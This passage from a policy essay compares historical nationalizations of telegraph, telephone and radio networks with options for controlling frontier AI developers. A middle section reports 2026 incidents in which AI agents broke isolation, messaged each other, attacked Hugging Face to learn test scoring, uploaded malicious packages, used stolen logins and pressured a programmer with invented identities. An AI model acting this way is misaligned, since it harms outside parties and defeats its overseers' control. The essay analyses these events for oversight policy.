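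| French telephone, 1889 | Company's high prices and telegraph revenue; seizure after the licence expired | 11.3 million francs, including interest | Shortage for some 80 years, then rapid growth | Early digital exchange; Minitel | Network too small for the US Army in 1917 | Parliament controlled the money but often refused it | Sale of shares from 1997 |
| Manitoba telephone, 1908 | Rates the province could not regulate; negotiated purchase | $3.3 million in bonds | Rates fell, then rose; telephones more than tripled by the end of 1914 | Little evidence | Not an issue | Cabinet set rates until a regulator took over in 1912 | Privatization in 1996 |
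| British telephone, 1912 | Fear of an uncontrolled private monopoly; purchase as the licence expired | £12.5 million | Slow growth at first, faster in the 1920s | Strong research, slow replacement of exchanges | Tapping without a statute until 1985 | Ministers answered to Parliament but kept tapping figures secret | Privatization in 1984 |
| American radio, 1917 | War and distrust of a foreign-owned company; temporary possession and some purchases | Payments to owners, plus about $3 million for purchases | Vacuum tube production rose roughly fiftyfold | Rapid progress under military orders and patent protection | Navy closed or ran every station | Navy bought stations without telling Congress | Return in 1920 |
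| American wires, 1918 | War and an older wish for public ownership; temporary possession | Guaranteed income; $9.2 million to cover AT&T's shortfall | Higher rates | AT&T's engineers stayed in charge | No known case of a spy caught | Courts deferred to the president; Congress ended control | Return after one year |
| British overseas cables, 1947 | Coordination and defence; nationalization | Compensation to shareholders | Radio had already taken much of the traffic | Little evidence | State could already read telegrams | Collection of telegrams stayed secret until 1967 | Sale of shares from 1981 |

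Governments kept four of the five networks they bought for more than 70 years, and the fifth, Cable and Wireless, for 34. The two American wartime takeovers ended within three years, largely because the original owners still existed and wanted their property back.

The price a government paid depended heavily on the owners' legal rights, which were much stronger in Manitoba than in Britain in 1912. France was an exception, because the company there received a high price per subscriber even though its licence had expired.

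After takeovers, prices and growth rose in some places and fell in others. Ministers in Manitoba and MPs in Britain cut rates too far, while French deputies kept rates high and spent the profits elsewhere. In all three places, politicians made decisions about prices or investment for reasons other than the network's needs. Switzerland's telephones and France's later recovery show that state ownership did not make this inevitable. Wallsten's European data stop in 1914, so they include the French shortage but not the recovery.

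Among the seven cases, technical progress was fastest in wartime radio, where military orders and patent protection contributed more than the Navy's ownership of stations. The evidence that state ownership improved security is weak in every case, because governments could already censor cables, demand telegrams or close radio stations without owning the networks.

Legislatures often discovered too late what officials were doing, as with Scudamore's use of savings bank money and the Navy's radio purchases. Congress soon heard about the effects of the American telephone takeover, however, because customers noticed them at once.

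## What carries over to frontier AI and what does not

A government that bought a telegraph company got wires that stayed in place and customers who had few alternatives, but one that bought Anthropic or OpenAI could not count on keeping either the company's assets or its customers.

### Wires, weights and people

After the British Post Office took over the telegraphs in 1870, it could lose clerks and still own the lines. Most of a frontier AI developer's value lies in its model weights and in the researchers who can produce the next ones, and researchers who dislike a new public employer can join a competitor. When the US Post Office took control of AT&T's network in 1918, it kept the company's managers partly because they still worked for AT&T, whose shareholders had kept their property.

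Weights also differ from wires because a thief can copy them and have a working model, possibly without the owner noticing. Stealing a telegraph line yields only copper. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites RAND Corporation research suggesting that companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined foreign state without their government's help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that in 2024 no company met the third of RAND's five security levels, so none could reliably stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee.

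This is a better security argument than Burleson had in 1918, but it supports government help with security more than government ownership, as the wartime encryption of the London–Washington telephone link suggests.

Data centres stay in place, but they often belong to a company other than the AI developer. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2024 and was its main supplier of computing for training (Grogan, 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*). A state that bought Anthropic would therefore be in a similar position to Britain in 1868, when it agreed to buy the telegraph companies before it understood their leases on railway land. Amazon also sells competing models, so it could bargain hard.

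### Rivals at home and abroad

Many AI customers can change supplier in an afternoon, whereas a Parisian who wanted a telephone in 1900 could only wait for the state's next exchange or go without. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October, an entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

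Grogan goes further, arguing that open models have already caught up for most tasks. Epoch AI's figures do not support that, and a half-year lag matters a good deal for an ability like breaking into computers. But the gaps are small enough that little remains of the natural monopoly argument for state ownership of a model developer. The network effect is also weaker than it was for telephones. Subscribers to Glasgow's two telephone systems could not ring each other, whereas someone who uses one AI model loses nothing directly if a neighbour uses another.

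The main bottleneck in telephony was the line to the customer, but AI's bottlenecks may be elsewhere. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) describes AI as a stack of chips, cloud computing, models and applications, in which a company that controls one layer can shut competitors out of the next. It proposes an expert agency that would require fair access to essential inputs and police companies' conduct without specifying the technology. New Zealand's experience supports this proposal, since a new telephone company there spent years in court over access to the old monopoly's lines. But the access rule would have exemptions for national security and safety, and these could cover the most capable models, which competitors want most.

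Foreign rivals also limit what a government can achieve by controlling its own developers. France's telephone shortage did not help any foreign telephone company win French customers, but if the United States stopped its developers for a year, Chinese developers could overtake them. Closing the seven-month gap might take them longer than seven months, because the gap does not measure how fast they would progress alone. Some developers catch up partly by training on the leaders' output, and they would have less to copy if a leader stopped releasing models.

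### Months instead of decades

Britain took three and a half years to get from Scudamore's first recommendation to the transfer of the telegraphs. France spent seven years arguing with its telephone company over the price. These delays did limited harm because the equipment lasted so long. Britain's last Strowger telephone exchange closed about a century after the system was invented. By contrast, the best score on an Epoch AI test of reasoning about furniture assembly rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, so a model would be obsolete by the time a court finished a seven-year valuation.

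Janson and Yoo's rule, that governments run an industry best when its technology is stable and needs little new investment, is a stronger argument against a state AI developer than against a state telephone network. French telephone exchanges waited decades for Parliament to approve enough funding, but an AI developer that waited even one year could fall behind models that anyone can download.

However, fast change helps the public in one way, by exposing underinvestment sooner. Manitoba's ministers could ignore depreciation for several years because telephone equipment took about twelve years to wear out. If a state AI developer stopped investing, its users would notice within months.

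Governments can sometimes act quickly. Military orders raised American production of vacuum tubes about fiftyfold during the First World War, but private manufacturers made the tubes. That precedent supports large government orders for AI much better than it supports a government laboratory.

### From bad service to break-ins

The R Street Institute rightly observes that every revolution in communications brings calls for central control in the name of safety or security. But the danger has changed, because frontier AI could harm people who don't use it. When the only telephone line from Paris to Marseille was out of order for a third of a year, the outage mainly affected people who needed to call Marseille.

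In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit flaws in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, were leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

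Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand the significance of what the team had seen, and the tests resumed. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until July 20.

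Anthropic reported four break-ins by its own models, all during tests in which the models had internet access by mistake. In the case that worried Anthropic most, the model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and missed one of the four incidents, which staff found while gathering records for METR.

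A government body had the same trouble, which suggests that state control of a test does not in itself make it safe. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them open internet access. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. One agent invented several identities to press a programmer into accepting malicious code, but the programmer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider the risks of open internet access as models improved.

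These incidents threatened people who were not customers. Telephone subscribers who disliked Burleson's rates knew whom to blame and complained to Congress, but Hugging Face could not have known what OpenAI was testing. The nearest historical parallel is radio interference, which Daniels thought required a government monopoly but Congress left to a regulator. That precedent favours regulating AI over owning it. An important difference is that a regulator can shut down a radio station at once, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after its weights have spread.

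### What a purchase would cost

The Associated Press put Anthropic's market value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. The table compares that with what Britain paid for its telegraphs. The figures for national income and government revenue are rounded.

| | British telegraph, 1870 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the business | £5.85 million | $1.75 trillion |
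| National income or GDP | £1 billion | $32 trillion |
| Price as a share of the economy | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| A year of central government revenue | £75 million | $5.5 trillion |
| Price as a share of that revenue | 8% | 32% |

As a share of national income, Anthropic would cost about nine times as much as the telegraph companies cost Britain, and it is one of several frontier developers. If we include what Britain paid the railways and spent on repairs and new lines, the telegraph cost about 1 percent of national income, and Anthropic would still cost more than five times as much. The gap is smaller relative to government revenue, because modern governments collect a larger share of national income.

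The state would own a business in return, so the price would not be a pure loss. But if it borrowed $1.75 trillion at 4 percent, it would owe $70 billion a year in interest before it paid for any new chips or researchers. Britain's state telegraph failed to cover the interest on its debt in most years, and its wires lasted much longer than an AI model does.

How a government sets the price matters as much as when it buys. Under the 1868 formula of twenty times annual profit, Anthropic would have to earn $87.5 billion a year for the price to reach $1.75 trillion. In 1912, Britain paid only for the telephone company's plant. It could impose those terms because the company's licence was ending. Anthropic has no such licence, and the US Constitution would normally entitle its shareholders to the market price.

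That price would be hard to set, because Fortune's reports imply that Anthropic's value ranged from under $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion in its first two weeks of trading. Waiting can also raise the price. Grogan lists valuations of $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $380 billion in February 2026. By the first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about 28 times its March 2025 valuation, although investors had also added tens of billions of dollars in new capital. Schneier and Sanders's plan avoids the higher price only if the companies fail.

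#### Announcing the purchase in advance

The old cases show that owners respond to the terms they expect. Britain's telegraph companies stopped extending their lines and let them deteriorate before the purchase. Bell kept building in Manitoba, probably because it expected payment for whatever it built.

Suppose Congress announced that it would buy an AI developer in a year for twenty times its pre-tax profit over that year. If the company cancelled $1 billion of research, the state would have to pay $20 billion more. If Congress offered only the value of physical property, the company would have reason to buy chips and neglect research. A promise to pay the market price would discourage research less, since investors value research that will bring profits later.

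Even then, the announcement would change the share price. American courts usually ignore a change in value that the government's own project causes, so a judge would have to estimate what the shares would have been worth without the announcement. A telegraph company's wires could only decay during the notice period, but an AI company's researchers would have a year to find other jobs.

Threats can have a similar effect without any purchase. After the Commerce Department's order in June led Anthropic to withdraw two models, the technology analyst David Linthicum said he expected a "chilling effect" on research (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). In October Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of possible political backlash over its views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The share price presumably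 already reflects some of that risk. A government that later bought the company would benefit from a discount it had helped create, as Webb accused the British government of trying to do in 1899.

### Testing each form of control

#### Full ownership

Britain's purchase of the telegraphs is the closest precedent for nationalizing frontier AI, because the state bought working companies whose right to operate had no end date. Telegrams became cheaper after the purchase, which supports the hope that a public owner can widen access quickly. But the service ran deficits, which weakens the case for any plan that depends on profits.

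High prices and small budgets held back French telephones only because nobody else could offer telephone service. A government that wanted AI to advance slowly might welcome the same effect, but an underfunded state developer would slow AI only if the government also restrained its private and foreign competitors. A tight budget would probably reduce safety research as well.

#### Temporary possession

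The American takeover of 1918 shows that a government can take control very quickly and give it back a year later. It provides little evidence that changing who has ultimate control improves security, or that officials without technical staff can run what they have taken, since AT&T's managers kept running the network.

Temporary possession is a stronger tool for AI than it was for telephones. A year was too short to change the telephone network much, but within weeks a government could stop a training run, or hold back a model while software companies repaired the flaws the model had found in their products.

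A takeover of a frontier AI company would be harder to undo than the 1918 takeover of the telegraph and telephone networks. Postmaster General Burleson returned the same wires he had taken, but officials who had copied a model's weights could keep them, and researchers who had left might not come back. A law granting this power would need to specify when officials must delete their copies. It would also need to allow takeovers in fewer circumstances than the 1918 law, which let the president act whenever he judged it necessary.

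#### Equity stakes

None of the seven takeovers began with a minority shareholding. RCA is the nearest case, because the Navy helped to create the company and had an officer at its board meetings. However, the Navy could not make RCA share its patents. Voting shares would have given the government more power.

*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends the recent deals for public stakes and argues that critics overlook their "civic dividends". The financial benefit is easier to measure. Five percent of Anthropic was worth about $87.5 billion after the first day of trading.

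A stake that pays income would give the government a reason to want faster releases, much as the royalty gave Britain's Post Office a reason to want more telephones. The government could instead hold a share that pays no income but carries a veto over risky training, which would function much like a licence.

#### A single state-led project

Burleson wanted one national telephone system and Daniels wanted one national radio service, but Congress gave neither a permanent government monopoly. Wartime radio offers some support for a single AI project. The Navy gave a General Electric engineer information about every competing system, and AI developers working together could similarly share what they learned about safety. The international evidence on telephones weighs against a single project, since competition usually brought faster growth.

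Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should start such a project but describes what would make one safe. Congress would give an expert board power to block new training. Staff would have to show that each stage was safe before starting the next, and anyone could object through a protected channel. An emergency reporting system would be modeled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959, which cut the time urgent warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. OpenAI's experience between May and July shows why any developer, public or private, needs something similar.

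The government might not have to buy a company to create the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests it could use the Defense Production Act to direct scarce AI chips to one site, which would in effect prevent frontier training elsewhere. It is uncertain whether courts would accept this.

If competition led developers to skip safety tests, the case for it would be much weaker. But the managers of a national project would still have a reason to hurry, because Chinese developers are about seven months behind.

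#### Licences with inspectors

Manitoba's utilities commissioner quickly restored adequate telephone rates, which is an encouraging precedent. Britain's telephone licences are a warning, because the company let its spare capacity run down as its licence neared its end. Licensing each AI model need not have that effect, provided the licence does not let the state take over the business later. Wallsten's American results are also a warning, because telephones seem to have spread more slowly in states that regulated them.

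Inspectors need access that a company cannot withdraw. METR's team spent six days in total at OpenAI, by invitation. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They praised OpenAI's openness but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some decisions about the text. Britain's 1957 inquiry into telephone tapping had a comparable weakness, because most of its evidence came from the officials who had used the power to tap.

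A legal right of entry would solve that problem but would not reduce the volume of material to review. METR had more than a thousand extremely long records to examine and relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes. A regulator would need its own computing power and skilled staff.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that regulation start before a model exists. A company would tell the regulator about a large training run in advance and eventually have to show that it was acceptably safe. Auditors could detect secret runs by sending coded questions to randomly chosen chips, since a chip busy with undeclared work might respond late. Companies that refused to cooperate could lose access to advanced chips. The plan's weakness is that it uses computing power as a measure of danger. Grogan notes that OpenAI used less computing power to pre-train GPT-5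 than the earlier GPT-4.5, so a fixed threshold could miss some of the most capable models.

The June order against Anthropic shows why a regulator should publish its standards. According to Roytburg, media reports traced the order to Amazon researchers who had gotten Fable to reveal software flaws by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the problem minor, and dozens of security executives said any model able to write secure code could do the same. Amazon had a stake in Anthropic and also sold competing models. Without a published test, outsiders could not tell whether the government had acted on a real danger or a competitor's complaint.

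Telephone regulators could also correct most of their mistakes the following year, but an AI regulator could not reverse the mistake of letting a company publish dangerous weights. That is a good reason to inspect models before and during training as well as at release.

### If the aim is safety

Supporters of nationalization can fairly object that most of the historical evidence concerns prices, growth and waiting lists, while they are worried about controlling a dangerous technology. Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, and the number of households with access would be a poor measure of how well such a weapon is controlled. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

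A careful public owner might make better decisions than a private company because it would count losses that shareholders don't bear. Suppose that releasing a model three months early would earn a company $2 billion but carry a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the country should wait. But shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. If it is worth $1.75 trillion, their expected loss is $1.75 billion, and the early release looks profitable to them.

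A regulator could order the same delay, but it would first have to learn about the danger from the company and might then have to defend the order in court, whereas a government that owned the company could simply stop. This is the best argument for public ownership, and the history of cheap telegrams and slow telephone exchanges under state ownership does not refute it.

It does assume that the owner knows what its staff are doing and wants to be careful. Scudamore spent £800,000 on telegraph lines without Parliament's consent. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a government programme to race towards artificial general intelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the main goal of such a project would probably be to get there before America's adversaries. A government in that race would have its own reasons to release or use a model early, even without shareholders.

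A government that controlled frontier AI could also hide what it was doing. American agencies secretly collected telegrams for thirty years under SHAMROCK. *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, argues that the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the country's nuclear weapons plants and laboratories after the Second World War, put bombs ahead of electricity and lied about its tests near Las Vegas. It also blames the commission for the later decline of nuclear power. That explanation is too simple, because high construction costs stopped many reactors.

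Private companies have reasons to race and keep secrets too. AISI published its own failure within months, but it had no model to sell and was not racing another country to build one. Its example is therefore better evidence for having governments inspect AI than for having them develop it.

Finally, a government can use its power over a developer to settle a dispute. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Anthropic kept its policy, but if the government had owned the company, the president could have replaced the managers who refused.

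Supporters could reduce these dangers by giving a separate body the power to stop a state developer. Congress did something similar for nuclear power in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and created an independent regulator, partly because the commission both promoted the technology and judged its safety.
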